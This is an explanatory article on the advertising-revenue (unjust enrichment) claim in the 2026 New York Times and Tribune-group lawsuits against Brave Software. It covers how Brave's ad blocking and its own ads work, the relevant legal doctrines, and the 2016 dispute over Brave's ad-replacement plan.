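# The ad-blocking claim in the 2026 newspaper lawsuits against Brave Software

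## The two lawsuits and the claim for advertising money

Brave Software is a San Francisco company that makes the Brave web browser and runs a search engine, Brave Search. The browser blocks ads on the pages its users visit, and Brave sells its own advertising. On November 2, 2026, The New York Times and three other newspapers sued the company in two parallel cases in federal court in Manhattan. Their main accusation is that Brave copies their articles and sells the text to AI companies. In both suits, the newspapers also allege that Brave made money from its own ads while blocking theirs, and they are seeking that money.

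They bring the claim under New York's law of unjust enrichment, which requires someone who has gained at another's expense to give up the gain if keeping it would be unfair. The claim got little attention when the newspapers sued. Slashdot's *The New York Times Sues Brave Web Browser For AI Scraping* (2026) reproduces a statement by the Times's spokesman Graham James, which is about stolen content and does not mention ads. Steven Lieberman, the newspapers' lawyer, likewise spoke to the press about "pirated reporting". Yet the advertising claim, as the newspapers have framed it, could succeed even if a court rejected every accusation of copying.

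### Who is suing Brave

The New York Times Company sued Brave Software, Inc. first. The publishers of the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and the Orlando Sentinel sued hours later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave*. The Times's case is number 26-cv-9549 and the other is 26-cv-9554. Both are in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, the federal trial court for Manhattan, and Brave is the only defendant in each.

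*New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers* (Rijo, 2026), published by the advertising news site PPC Land, gives the most detailed account of the filings and quotes both complaints. Lieberman signed both complaints, which demand jury trials and share most of their language, including a comparison of Brave to a burglar who is also a "fence" for stolen goods. The Times lists over 10 million registered works, and the other three papers count over 2 million articles. Those registrations matter for copyright, but audience size matters more for the advertising claim, because Brave can block an ad only when a reader opens a page. The Times reports between 50 and 100 million users a week, but only those who read it in Brave's browser are relevant to the advertising claim.

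### The five counts

A count is one separate legal claim within a complaint. Rijo lists the same five in both cases:

1. Direct copyright infringement: the newspapers say Brave copied their articles to build its search index, and delivered further copies through its AI answer tool, its browser and its API (the paid service through which other companies' software searches the index).
2. Contributory copyright infringement: they say Brave induced its users and its AI customers to infringe, and supplied them with the means.
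3. Vicarious copyright infringement: they say Brave controls the products involved and profits from each response that the API returns.
4. Circumvention: they say the browser's paywall blocker breaks the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a federal law against getting around the technical locks on copyrighted works.
5. Unjust enrichment under New York law: they say Brave blocks publishers' ads and sells its own.

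Press reports differ on which claims the Times's own complaint contains. Stanciuc, relying on the legal news service MLex, mentions only copyright and circumvention claims for the Times, but all five claims for the other three papers. Rijo reports that both complaints contain all five, and he is probably right, since he quotes the unjust-enrichment count from both. Bot Mutiny's *Brave Sued by NYT, Daily News, Tribune, Sentinel* (2026) also relays a TechCrunch report that the Times objects to the ad practice.

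The evidence for the copying counts has little bearing on the count about ads, called the ad-revenue count below. For instance, when the Times tested Brave's API with one of its own stories, the API returned 1,291 of the article's 1,295 words, according to Novaknown's *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026). That result is strong evidence for a copyright case, but it doesn't prove anything about advertising.

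When a Times subscriber opens an article in Brave's browser, she bypasses no paywall, and the page comes from the Times's own servers, not Brave's index. No AI company is involved. The newspapers could hardly base a claim about index copying or paywalls on her visit. But if the browser strips the ads from the page, the Times earns nothing from showing them to her, and Brave may earn something from an ad of its own. The ad-revenue count covers this situation, and would even if Brave had never built a search engine.

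Rijo's account is unclear about whether Brave's ads appear in the same spaces as the ads it blocks. He describes Brave as profiting from advertising that "it substitutes" for the newspapers' ads, which suggests that they do. But he describes the count itself more broadly, saying that Brave blocks publishers' ads and sells its own, wherever those may appear. Brave did once plan to fill publishers' ad spaces, and 17 newspaper publishers sent it a warning letter in 2016, which MarTech's *Newspapers try to block Brave browser's ad-substitution business model* covered. Blocking a newspaper's ad and selling a different one elsewhere is a less direct kind of taking than filling the newspaper's own ad space, and a court might well treat it differently.

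### What the newspapers want

In both complaints, Rijo reports, the newspapers state that the ad-revenue count "does not depend on any copying, reproduction, or distribution" of their content, which is unusual to stress in a lawsuit mostly about copying. They are probably tying the count to ads to avoid preemption, the rule that federal law displaces a state-law claim covering the same ground. Sookman (2025), writing about a ruling in the publisher Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI, notes that federal copyright law generally preempts unjust-enrichment claims over the use of copyrighted material.

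The newspapers want the advertising revenue that Brave earned while blocking their ads. This remedy, called disgorgement, requires a defendant to hand over what it gained rather than pay for what the plaintiff lost. In a hypothetical case where blocking costs a newspaper $100 in ad sales and Brave earns $10 from its own ads over the same visits, damages for the loss would be $100, but disgorgement would be $10. With disgorgement, the newspapers don't need to work out what each missing ad would have sold for, but they still have to connect Brave's revenue to visits to their own sites.

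Two larger sums in the coverage relate to the copyright claims. According to Novaknown, the Times cites $150,000 per article as the upper limit of copyright damages. In a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny, the three papers say Brave made more than $100 million "by copying and reselling publishers' work". Neither figure measures how much Brave earned from ads while blocking the newspapers' own.

The newspapers also ask for a court order to stop the conduct they complain of. Rijo does not say whether that order would cover ad blocking. If it did, it would restrict one of the browser's main features. However, a successful unjust-enrichment claim ordinarily ends in a payment, and a newspaper that wanted to forbid ad blocking would need to explain what legal right the blocking violates.

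### What New York law requires

Unjust enrichment does not require a contract between the two sides, nor a broken statute. The textbook case is a mistaken payment: a bank credits the wrong account, the account holder has done nothing wrong, and yet the money has to go back. Because the idea is so general, courts hold plaintiffs to a fixed set of elements. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, stated them in *Mandarin Trading v. Wildenstein* (2011), a dispute that grew out of the appraisal of a Gauguin painting. The plaintiff must show:

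- that the defendant was enriched;
- that this happened at the plaintiff's expense;
- that it is against equity and good conscience to let the defendant keep the gain.

The newspapers have to prove all three elements of their claim. Brave sells ads, so it has certainly received advertising money. The link between that money and the newspapers is harder to prove, because the money came from advertisers. A reader who installed an ad blocker might never have seen the newspapers' ads in any browser, in which case it is not obvious that Brave's income came at the newspapers' expense. Whether it would be against good conscience for Brave to keep the money is a matter of judgment, and depends partly on how one regards the reader's own choice to block ads.

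### A state claim in a federal court

Unjust enrichment is a state-law claim, and federal courts do not automatically hear state-law claims. The newspapers' surest basis for bringing the claim in federal court is supplemental jurisdiction. A federal statute lets a court already hearing a federal claim, such as one for copyright infringement, also decide state-law claims that form part of the same case. The usual test, from the Supreme Court's decision in *United Mine Workers v. Gibbs* (1966), is whether the claims arise from "a common nucleus of operative fact".

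The more firmly the newspapers insist that the ad-revenue count has nothing to do with copying, the safer it is from preemption, but the weaker its factual connection to the copyright claims becomes. Brave could argue that an index built by a crawler and an ad blocker in a browser involve separate facts. The newspapers would presumably answer that both involve one company profiting from their journalism, and that the browser is also part of the copyright and paywall counts. Federal courts are fairly generous in deciding whether state and federal claims share enough facts to be heard together, so the newspapers have a decent argument. Even if the claims are related closely enough, a judge may decline to hear a state claim that is novel or complex, or that remains after the federal claims have failed. The newspapers could then take the claim to a state court.

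Federal courts may also hear a purely state-law dispute if the opposing parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. The Times appears to meet the first condition, as a New York company suing a Californian one, though this also depends on where each is incorporated. The other case is less certain because the Daily News belongs to a limited partnership, and limited liability companies publish the Tribune and the Sentinel. Courts assign such entities to the states of their owners, so a single owner who shares a state with Brave would prevent the case from qualifying on this basis.

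### Which state's law

All four newspapers chose New York law, and Brave may object. The Times and the Daily News are in New York. The Tribune is in Chicago and the Sentinel is in Orlando, so any loss of their ad income presumably occurred in Illinois and Florida. Brave, which is in San Francisco, can argue that it designed its browser and collected its advertising money in California.

A federal court in Manhattan uses New York's choice-of-law rules to decide which state's law applies. If the competing laws do not differ in a way that matters, the court applies New York law. If they do, it applies the law of the state with the stronger connection to the dispute or the greater interest in it, considering where the parties are and where the conduct and the loss occurred. The court could apply different states' laws to different newspapers' claims.

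State laws on unjust enrichment differ. Florida's Supreme Court held in *Kopel v. Kopel* (2017) that the plaintiff must have conferred a benefit directly on the defendant. That would be a serious obstacle for the Orlando Sentinel, because the money went from advertisers to Brave. New York law does not require direct dealings, but courts there reject claims where the connection between the parties is too remote. California courts disagree about whether unjust enrichment is a separate claim; some treat it as a request for restitution on another legal basis. Illinois law is closer to New York's. The courts may never have to decide which state's law applies, because they generally infer consent when both sides argue under the law of the same state.

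A move to another court could matter more than the choice of state law. Brave might ask to transfer the cases to San Francisco, where it has been in litigation with the newspaper owner News Corp since March 2025. Brave sued first, after News Corp threatened to sue, according to Reuters' *News Corp sued by Brave Software, a Google search engine rival* (2025). News Corp countersued in July 2026 (Stempel, 2026). In its filing, News Corp (2026) accuses Brave of disguising its crawlers and supplying excerpts of up to about 250 words, five times the traditional length. The New York cases overlap with this one, which gives Brave an argument for having one court hear them all, but the overlap concerns copying, not the claim for advertising money.

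A transfer to San Francisco would change which appeals court's rulings bind the judge on the ad-revenue count. The San Francisco court would still use New York's rules to choose among state laws, because those rules continue to apply when a case is transferred at a defendant's request. On questions of federal law, however, it would follow its own appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. In *Best Carpet Values v. Google* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against website owners who wanted payment for ads that Google had shown over their pages, on the ground that federal law preempted their claim. A San Francisco judge would have to follow that decision or explain why the newspapers' claim is different, while a Manhattan judge may find it persuasive but is free to disagree with it.

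### Where the cases stand

No court has ruled on any of the claims. Bot Mutiny noted on November 3 that Brave did not immediately respond to Reuters, TechCrunch or The Verge when the newspapers sued. No press report up to early December 2026 appears to mention an answer, a request for transfer or a public statement about the suits. This silence is not revealing, because Brave's response in court may not be due yet. A defendant normally has 21 days to respond after being formally served with the complaint, but if it agrees to waive formal service, it has 60 days from the plaintiff's request to do so. If Brave agreed, its first response would be due in January 2027 at the earliest. It could then answer the allegations one by one or file a motion to dismiss, which asks the court to end a claim early because it would fail even if the alleged facts were true.

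Without a reply from Brave, Novaknown pieced together the company's side from a 2023 statement defending its right to make money from its search results and from the earlier case against News Corp. In that case, Reuters reported, Brave maintains that indexing websites is "fair use", the exception in copyright law that permits some copying without permission. Fair use may decide much of the dispute over the index, but it is a defence only to copyright claims. Brave will need a different defence to the ad-revenue count, which does not rest on copyright.

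## How Brave blocks ads, and which ads it sells

The strength of Brave's defense against the ad-revenue count depends partly on how its browser works. According to Brave's documentation, the browser does not put its own ads in the spaces where it has blocked a newspaper's ads, though some press accounts give that impression.

### How a newspaper earns money from an ad

When a reader opens an article, the newspaper's server usually sends the text with empty boxes where the ads will go. The ads come from elsewhere, typically within a second or so:

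1. The browser downloads scripts, which are small programs that run inside the page, from one or more advertising companies.
2. The scripts send out a description of each box. It includes the size of the box and the address of the page, and often a code that lets advertisers recognise the reader's browser from earlier visits to other sites.
3. Ad exchanges, which run auctions for these boxes, pass the description to companies that buy ads for their clients. Those companies' software returns bids. The newspaper's ad server (the software that decides which ad fills each box) compares the best bid with any ads the newspaper has sold directly, and picks one.
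4. The browser downloads the chosen ad and displays it. It also sends a signal that the ad has appeared.
5. The advertiser pays, usually at a price per thousand showings. The exchange and other intermediaries take their cuts, and the newspaper receives the rest some weeks later.

Most online ads depend on scripts from outside companies such as Google, according to the technology blog Geeks for your information. In the AdExchanger interview *Why Ad-Blocking Browser Brave Introduced Its Own Ads* (2026), Jean-Paul Schmetz, Brave's chief of ads, used $5 per thousand showings as a rough figure for publishers' income. At that rate, a newspaper earns half a cent each time an ad appears.

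### How Brave Shields stops the process

Brave Shields, the blocking system built into the browser, usually acts at the first step. Before the browser requests a script or an image, Shields compares the address with its filter lists, which are text files of rules about what to block and hide. If a rule matches, the browser never sends the request. The advertising company's script doesn't arrive, so no exchange receives a description of the boxes and no advertiser bids. The newspaper earns nothing, but the advertiser also pays nothing and may spend the money on showing the ad to someone else.

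Most of these rules come from outside Brave. The company starts with lists from EasyList, EasyPrivacy and uBlock Origin and adds some of its own, according to its page about Shields. Volunteers maintain much of this material, and users of other browsers can install the same lists through an extension. Still, Brave chose the lists, helps fund the upkeep of lists like these, and turns blocking on by default.

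A rule that blocks requests to an invented advertising company could look like this:

`||adserver.example^$third-party`

Suppose an article on newspaper.example tries to load a script from cdn.adserver.example. The two bars make the rule apply to adserver.example and every address under it, such as cdn.adserver.example. The caret marks the end of the name, so the rule doesn't match longer names that begin the same way, such as adserver.example.org. The last part limits the rule to third-party requests, which go from a page on one site to a different site. The request for the script meets all these conditions, so the browser blocks it.

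Blocking the script may leave a blank space on the page, or a label reading "Advertisement" with nothing under it. Filter lists therefore contain a second type of rule that hides parts of the page. The rule `newspaper.example##.ad-box` would hide everything on that site labeled "ad-box" in the newspaper's code. These rules mostly affect the page's appearance, since the newspaper has usually already lost its payment because the request was blocked.

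The lists also cover many of the scripts publishers use to count readers. PPC Land's *Brave blocks your ads and sells its own* (2026) describes Brave's users as visiting publishers' sites without appearing in the sites' audience statistics. The newspapers' servers still receive a request for each article, but the newspapers may find it hard to tell from their usual statistics how many ads Brave has blocked.

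### What the default settings block

Shields is on by default, at a level called "standard". At this level, it generally doesn't block anything that comes from the site the reader is visiting. Brave's help page *How do I use Shields while browsing?* says that the browser does not block "first party" ads by default, only those that a site embeds from other sources. One reason it gives is that it can be hard to decide whether something like a sponsored blog post or a shop's description of its own products counts as an ad.

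Until September 2021, Shields also applied its lists to a site's own files. In *Improving privacy by improving Web compatibility* (2021), Brave's director of privacy, Peter Snyder, wrote that Brave made the change because the browser had gained other protections against tracking by the site itself, and because blocking a site's own files sometimes broke the page, which led users to turn Shields off. He said Brave would still block specific first-party requests it knew to be harmful or unwanted.

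Brave's test page *Network Requests* demonstrates the standard level with an image that a blocking rule covers. The image should load when it comes from the page's own site and fail to load when it comes from another site.

In principle, a newspaper could get its ads past the default settings by delivering them from its own site. Brave might argue in court that the newspapers could have avoided some of their losses this way. But it would be a big change, because even the ads that a newspaper's own staff sell usually pass through an outside company's ad server, and Shields blocks those too.

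Users can change the blocking in several ways:

- They can turn Shields off for a single site, which then displays everything it normally would.
- They can switch to the "aggressive" level, for one site or for all of them, which blocks first-party ads as well.
- They can allow all ads and trackers everywhere.
- They can turn individual filter lists on or off, or add their own.

Brave users cannot use the main switch to block trackers while letting ads through, because one setting controls both. Brave's reason is that most ads also try to track the reader. A Times subscriber who is happy to see the paper's ads therefore has to turn Shields off for the site or allow trackers along with the ads. By default, Brave blocks most of the ads.

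### The ads Brave sells

Brave runs a separate advertising business. In a post about its system for buying ads, Brave (2024) lists three types: images on the new-tab page, notifications, and ads on Brave Search. Brave pays users for some of these ads in a cryptocurrency, the Basic Attention Token (BAT), if they join its optional Brave Rewards programme.

| Type of ad | Where it appears | Must the user opt in? | Can it appear over a publisher's page? | What users receive |
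|---|---|---|---|---|
| New-tab images | The background of a newly opened tab | No, but users can turn them off | No | At least as much as Brave keeps, if they have joined Rewards and connected an account |
| Notifications | A small pop-up message on the screen | Yes | Yes | The same as for new-tab images |
| Search ads | Results pages on Brave Search | No, but paying subscribers don't see them | No | No promised share |

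**New-tab images.** In *New Tab Takeover*, a guide for advertisers, Brave offers nearly the whole screen on the first new tab after the browser starts and on every third new tab after that. Users see landscape photographs in between. When Brave introduced the format, the ads appeared on every fourth new tab. According to Brave's Rewards FAQ, the ads are on by default even for people who have never joined Rewards. Advertisers can choose which countries see an image but can't target people by interest, so what a user reads doesn't affect which image appears. The image appears only in the new tab and doesn't cover any part of a newspaper article open in another tab.

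**Notifications** are the ads most likely to appear while someone is reading a newspaper. The browser downloads a catalogue of ads and, on the user's device, chooses one that matches interests it has inferred from their browsing. The ad pops up as a message with a title of at most 30 characters and a text of at most 60. Clicking it opens the advertiser's page. Users can limit how many appear per hour. Brave's *Notification ads*, another guide for advertisers, says that the messages appear "over content at the browser level, not on web pages", and only to people who have opted in.

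Notifications are also the only one of the three ad types that Brave targets by what people read. Someone who often reads a newspaper's travel pages may be more likely to get an ad for a hotel. The newspapers could argue that their journalism makes these ads more valuable to Brave, even though the ads never take up space on their pages. The connection would be looser than in the case of a lost ad space, because the browser would be drawing on the reader's habits across every site she visits.

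Brave shows search ads to people who use its search engine, and chooses them mainly by the person's query and country. The ads left their test phase in May 2024 after 18 months, PPC Land reports. They appear before the reader opens any newspaper article from the results. Brave Search also works in other companies' browsers. When someone uses it in Chrome without an ad blocker, Brave can earn money from a search ad, and the newspapers that person visits still show their own ads. The newspapers would have trouble claiming that income.

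Under the standard setting, Shields does not block Brave's search ads, because they come from the site the user is visiting. A commenter on gHacks' *Better understanding Brave Browser's content blocker* objected that the default mode exists only "to block the ads of competitors". The same rule lets Google's search ads through, as the commenter noted, and would also allow ads that a newspaper delivered itself. But the rule favours companies that can run their own advertising systems, including Brave. In an FAQ written during the test phase, Brave said it took no measures against people who blocked its search ads.

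Brave used to sell a fourth type of ad, which appeared in Brave News, a feed of articles inside the browser. It has apparently stopped selling these ads. On October 31, 2025, it removed all mention of them from the 2024 post, though its Rewards page still lists them. Because the newspapers want money that Brave has already earned, these ads could still matter to the lawsuits even if Brave no longer sells them. Brave also shows "house ads" for its own products, which no outside advertiser pays for.

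### How Brave and its users divide the money

When Brave launched its notifications in 2019, it promised users 70% of the revenue and kept 30%, according to AdExchanger's *Brave Launches Ad And Rewards Platform, Pitting The Browser Against Ad Tech*. Brave still gives the 70% figure on its Rewards page, but it promises less in its newer terms of service, which it last updated on November 26, 2025. Under those terms, users get a share "equal to or greater than" the share Brave keeps, so they could get as little as half. Brave also calls the users' share an approximate target and does not guarantee it in any given month.

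Of $10 in advertising revenue, Brave keeps $3 under the older promise and could keep $5 under the newer one. In many cases, it keeps all $10. Users who haven't joined Rewards earn nothing from new-tab images. If users have joined but haven't connected an account to receive payments, the terms let Brave keep all the revenue and spend it as it likes. Users who miss the deadline for claiming a payment lose it.

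According to *Helpful Info & FAQ for Brave Users*, a guide on Brave's community forum, most users who did everything right earned only 1 to 3 BAT a month as of September 2025, worth about 15 to 45 cents. A new-tab image or notification typically paid 0.005 BAT, less than a tenth of a cent.

Brave promises users a share of ad revenue only from what its terms call "User-Owned Ad Space", meaning the browser's own interface and the device's notifications. This doesn't include web pages, even Brave's own, so users have no promised share of search-ad revenue. Brave could cite this definition as evidence that it treats the browser and the web page as separate places, but the definition only determines how Brave divides its revenue with users. It doesn't commit Brave to keeping its ads off other companies' pages.

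Newspapers receive no automatic share. Rewards users can pass tokens on to websites, but only if the sites have signed up, and Brave may take a fee of up to 5%. Brave also says on its Rewards page that it sets aside part of the ad revenue for participating sites when users haven't connected an account. The newer terms don't include this commitment.

Two details in these documents could complicate the newspapers' case. First, the terms are a contract with Brave Software International SEZC, a Cayman Islands company, and describe it as the recipient of the ad revenue it shares with users. The newspapers sued only Brave Software, Inc., so they may have to show that the money reached the American company or that the court should treat the two companies as one.

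The other is a lack of records. Brave says that neither it nor its advertisers know what users view online, because the browser matches ads on the device and reports the results anonymously. If this is accurate, Brave cannot look up how many notifications appeared while people were reading the Times. The newspapers would need another way to connect Brave's revenue to their sites, such as estimating how much time Brave's users spend on them.

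### Two meanings of "replacing" an ad

People who say that Brave "replaces" newspapers' ads could mean in-page replacement, where Brave would remove an ad from a newspaper's page and put its own ad in the same space. They could also mean that Brave blocks ads on the newspaper's page and separately sells ads elsewhere, such as on the new-tab page. In-page replacement would give the newspapers the simpler case, because Brave would be selling space that they had created.

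Press accounts of the complaints suggest, without clearly stating, that Brave puts its own ads in the newspapers' web pages. Rijo refers in his summary to revenue that Brave made "replacing ads". Hüber, in *Browser* (2026), an article for the German technology site ComputerBase, writes that Brave blocks the publishers' ads and replaces them with its own advertising spaces. He credits TechCrunch as his source, so his wording may not closely match the complaint's. Neither account identifies a Brave ad that appeared inside a newspaper's page.

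Brave denies that it does this. On its Rewards page, it tells users that its ads "do not replace the ads that the Brave Browser blocks on web pages". Brave said much the same when it first previewed the notifications. In 2016, it did plan to replace ads within web pages, but it later added an undated note to the post describing that plan, saying that it "has not yet displayed ads on any pages". In the note, Brave leaves open the possibility of placing ads on the pages of publishers who agree to it.

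Luke Mulks, then in charge of Brave's business operations, gave a similar account around the spring of 2023. He told AdExchanger, for its article *Brave Software Prepares For Its Next Challenge*, that the company had not "crossed the threshold" into placing ads on publishers' pages. He expected it to do so eventually and to give publishers a large share of the revenue.

All of these statements come from Brave, which has an interest in the matter. But its guides for advertisers are harder to dismiss, because Brave wrote them to sell ads and would have good reason to mention space on the Times's pages if it could offer any. The guides describe only ads on the new-tab page and in notifications.

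In *The cowardice of Brave* (Practical Typography, 2019), Matthew Butterick, who publishes an ad-free website, accused Brave of "layering ads" over his work. He acknowledged that Brave shows ads as system notifications rather than inserting banners into the page, but he considered the distinction "hairsplitting" because a reader who sees an ad pop up over an article will naturally connect the two.

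Given the ads Brave sells today, Butterick's argument is probably the closest the newspapers can get to a claim of in-page replacement. Dustin Cha made a similar argument in 2026. He is co-CEO of Ad-Shield, which helps publishers recover income lost to ad blockers, so he has a commercial interest in the dispute. PPC Land reports that he pointed to Brave's own description of notifications as ads delivered "as the user browses the web".

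Brave's notification ads do not depend on its ad blocking. Brave tells users on its forum that they can leave Shields on and still receive the notifications, because these are not part of any web page. A Rewards user who turns Shields off for the Times should see the paper's ads and could still get a notification from Brave while reading. Someone who leaves Shields on but never joins Rewards should see neither. Replacing ads within the page would depend on blocking, because Brave could fill the newspaper's ad space only after removing what was there.

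The available evidence therefore supports the second meaning, that Brave blocks ads on newspapers' pages and sells its own elsewhere. To prove in-page replacement, the newspapers will need an example, such as a screenshot of a Brave ad in one of their own ad spaces. They don't need one for the broader version of the claim, because Brave openly promotes both its ad blocking and its advertising. According to PPC Land, Brave attracts users by blocking publishers' ads and then earns money by showing those users its own.

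## The 2016 plan to replace ads and the newspapers' warning

In January 2016, Brave announced a plan to put its own ads on publishers' pages. Within three months, The New York Times and 16 other newspaper companies had sent a letter threatening to sue. The letter was a precursor to the ad-revenue count in the 2026 lawsuits, but in 2016 the publishers relied on different legal theories and objected to a different kind of advertising.

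### What Brave planned

Brendan Eich, Brave's founder, had earlier co-founded Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In *How to Fix the Web*, the post that launched the Brave browser, he argued that most websites need advertising because many people can't afford to pay for every site they use. He also thought ad blockers were putting this income at risk. Brave would block existing ads and trackers, then insert its own ads "only in a few standard-sized spaces".

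A week later, Brave said users could allow all ads, block all ads, or keep the default setting, "Replace Ads". In a post about payments, Brave explained that the browser would find a suitable space on the page and request ads for it from Brave's ad network. With the request, the browser would send a few broad interest categories drawn from the user's browsing history and the page. It would then choose from the list of ads the network returned. Brave said it would place fewer ads than it blocked.

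Publishers would get 55% of what advertisers paid, and Brave, the user and the company that matched ads to spaces would get 15% each. Engadget's *Former Mozilla CEO's browser blocks (and replaces) web ads* (2016) gave the same shares for publishers, Brave and ad suppliers on launch day, but other accounts differ slightly. Business Insider and The Christian Science Monitor's *'Brave' new browser to block bad ads, pay customers* put the user's share at 10 to 15%. The Parallax's *Brave* (2016) assigned one of the 15% shares to "the advertiser", probably by mistake, since the advertiser supplies the money. Brave New Coin's *Brave to offer publishers, users, and advertisers a cut of the profits* identified the recipient of that share as Sonobi, an advertising technology company.

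Brave also put the publishers' share at 70%. This added the user's 15% to the publishers' 55%, because the browser would donate the user's share to websites unless she chose to keep it. But the donation would go to the sites she visited most, which might not include the newspaper whose ads Brave had replaced.

Brave said publishers typically received only about 45% of what advertisers spent. Its plan offered newspapers 55%, but the bigger share would not necessarily have meant more money, because Brave would show fewer ads. If a page's original ads brought in $20, a newspaper keeping 45% would earn $9. If Brave's ads brought in $10, the newspaper would earn $5.50.

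### The newspapers' letter

Lawyers for the 17 companies wrote to Eich on April 7, 2016. The companies published more than 1,200 newspapers, according to the Newspaper Association of America's *Digital Publishers Put Brave Software on Notice for Substituting Ads* (2016). One of the companies was Tribune Publishing, which then owned the Chicago Tribune and the Orlando Sentinel. The Daily News is the only one of the four newspapers now suing Brave whose owner at the time did not sign the letter.

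The association later renamed itself the News Media Alliance and hosts the full letter (News Media Alliance, 2016). The publishers' main argument was that Brave would use journalism it had not paid for to sell advertising. They called this "indistinguishable from a plan to steal our content to publish on your own website". They cited Brave's sales pitch, which promised advertisers access to all the top publishers through a single channel. They wrote that their industry spent more than $5 billion a year on reporting in the United States and that online ads helped them offer it free or cheaply.

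The publishers also refused any share of Brave's revenue. David Chavern, the association's head, told Poynter (2016) that Brave's offer was like taking $10 out of someone's pocket and giving $5 back.

They listed several legal theories:

- **Copyright infringement.** They called Brave's use of their articles "unauthorized republication" and mentioned damages of up to $150,000 per work. As MediaPost's *Ad-Blocking Browser Brave Fires Back At News Industry* explained the theory, Brave would be reproducing articles, photos and videos without the original ads.
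- **Trademark violations.** They said Brave would confuse readers and weaken the newspapers' brands by using their names to sell its ads.
- **Unfair competition and misappropriation.** They accused Brave of planning to exploit their work for its own business, in breach of federal and state law.
- **Breach of contract.** They said the plan violated their websites' terms of use.
- **Unauthorized access.** They said Brave would be entering their websites without permission.

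The newspapers also reserved "other causes of action" but did not name unjust enrichment or explain in any detail how their legal theories would apply. To win on breach of contract, for example, they would have had to show that Brave itself, not just the reader using its browser, had agreed to their terms.

### Brave's reply

Brave responded the same day in a statement that CoinDesk printed in full in *Bitcoin Browser Brave Draws Fire from Major News Publishers*. Brave made most of the same points in a longer post on its own site.

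Brave's main answer to the copyright theory was that browsers do not republish anything. A browser assembles the newspaper's article and the outside companies' ads into a page on the reader's computer, and doesn't distribute the result to other computers. Brave argued that if changing a page's appearance counted as republication, then Safari's Reader mode, text-only browsers and screen readers for people with impaired vision would be republishing pages too.

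Brave based its defence of ad blocking on the design of the web. Publishers write their pages in HTML, which leaves much of the presentation to the reader's software. Brave concluded that users may view the content in any form their chosen software can produce, and that browsers may ignore or rearrange any part of it. Brave called the letter "the first shot" in a war on all ad blockers and promised to fight on the side of internet users.

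Chavern told Poynter that Brave's remark about all ad blockers was "false on its face". He was objecting to Brave's plan to remove publishers' ads and substitute ones it had sold itself. Brave's argument seems much stronger for blocking than for replacement. A screen reader doesn't sell the space an ad would have filled, and a reader's right to remove an ad doesn't obviously give the browser's maker a right to profit from that space, particularly if replacement is the default. But Brave's users could have switched replacement off, and those who kept it would have received part of the money.

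Brave objected to the publishers' statement that it had offered an "unspecified percentage" of revenue. The objection was fair, because Brave had published the 55% figure in January. But it exaggerated when it said the split had been "fixed" since then, because in January it had written only that it aimed to pay at least 55%.

Brave was less consistent about whose ads it would replace. In its post, it denied replacing publishers' ads, because it left alone anything from the publisher itself. In its statement to CoinDesk, it said that it "blocks and replaces only third-party ads and trackers". Both can be true only if ads delivered by outside companies don't count as the publisher's. The newspapers were unlikely to accept that definition, since outside companies deliver most online ads and the newspapers earn money from them.

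Brave also attacked the advertising it was blocking. It said outside ad companies had recently spread malware through the Times's and the BBC's websites, and it accused newspapers of condemning government surveillance while letting advertisers track their readers. Chavern partly conceded the broader point, telling Poynter that publishers needed to clean up their own sites. When Brave offered to meet the publishers, he replied that it should have consulted them before releasing the product.

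### Whether Brave ever replaced ads

No lawsuit appears to have followed the letter, and Brave at first continued with its plan. In late April, CoinDesk's *Brave’s Bitcoin Browser ‘Full Steam Ahead’ Despite Publisher Uproar* (2016) reported that the letter had not stopped the company "from releasing ad-replacing tech". In August, The Parallax wrote in the present tense that Brave "gives" publishers 55% of the ad revenue. Both accounts suggest that Brave was already replacing ads.

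But Brave often described unfinished features in the present tense, and reporters may have copied this. Brave New Coin quoted a passage in which the company wrote that each ad request "is anonymous". The same passage still appears in an archive section of Brave's *Frequently Asked Questions*, under a June 2022 note that the feature "was never shipped and was never live to users". When the newspapers sent their letter, Poynter could not tell whether people testing the browser were seeing replacement ads.

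Brave moved on to other ways of raising money for publishers. From September 2016, users could load bitcoin into the browser and send small payments to sites whose ads they were blocking, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Can Brave's Bitcoin Payment Platform Save Online Publishing?* In older text on its French FAQ page, *Foire aux questions*, Brave calls ad replacement a "proposal" from 2016 and says its focus for 2017 was the Basic Attention Token and opt-in ads. Those ads became the notifications it launched in 2019.

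In-page replacement therefore probably never became a working business, though Brave may have tested it on a small scale. The evidence that Brave never released it comes mostly from the company's own 2022 note and the notes it added to its 2016 posts. Invoices to advertisers or a copy of the browser from 2016 would be better evidence.

### How News Corp tells the story

News Corp revisited the episode on July 21, 2026, in its own court case with Brave. Its subsidiary Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, had signed the 2016 letter. News Corp's *Defendants’ Answer and Counterclaims* (2026) describes the plan as part of a history of "siphoning revenues from publishers". It also states, "on information and belief", that in response to the letter Brave "no longer operates its ad-replacement scheme". Lawyers use "on information and belief" for things their client believes but doesn't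 know first-hand.

The words "no longer" imply that Brave once replaced ads, which Brave denies. But News Corp gives no example of a replaced ad, and it also describes the scheme as something Brave "announced it would" do. News Corp may be wrong about why Brave dropped the plan, too. Brave had said in January 2016 that users would start earning ad money only once it had enough users to attract advertisers, so it may have dropped the plan for commercial reasons.

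News Corp's statement is awkward for the Times and the other three newspapers if their ad-revenue count refers to in-page replacement. News Corp has little to gain by making Brave look better, because two of its subsidiaries have brought counterclaims against the company. If even News Corp believes that Brave has stopped replacing ads, a judge or jury may wonder why the four newspapers say otherwise. The newspapers could base the claim on 2016 instead, but they would have to prove that Brave earned money from replacing ads that year, and after ten years it might be too late to recover that money.

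The four newspapers are not parties to News Corp's case, so the statement does not bind them. It also wouldn't be enough to win a motion to dismiss, but would matter more later, when the newspapers have to produce evidence.

If the count means that Brave blocks ads on newspapers' pages and sells others elsewhere in the browser, News Corp's statement does little to weaken it. News Corp uses "ad-replacement scheme" to mean the plan to strip ads from websites and substitute Brave's own. Brave could have abandoned that plan and still be earning money from ads shown as new-tab images and notifications. News Corp had no particular reason to discuss those ads, because its subsidiaries' counterclaims are only about copyright.

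### From several theories to one

The publishers challenged Brave's ads under several legal theories in 2016, but judging by the five counts that Rijo lists, the newspapers challenge the ads only under unjust enrichment in 2026.

| Theory | Use against Brave's ads in 2016 | Use in the 2026 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Yes | Three counts, about copying and not ads |
| Trademark violations | Yes | None |
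| Unfair competition and misappropriation | Yes | None |
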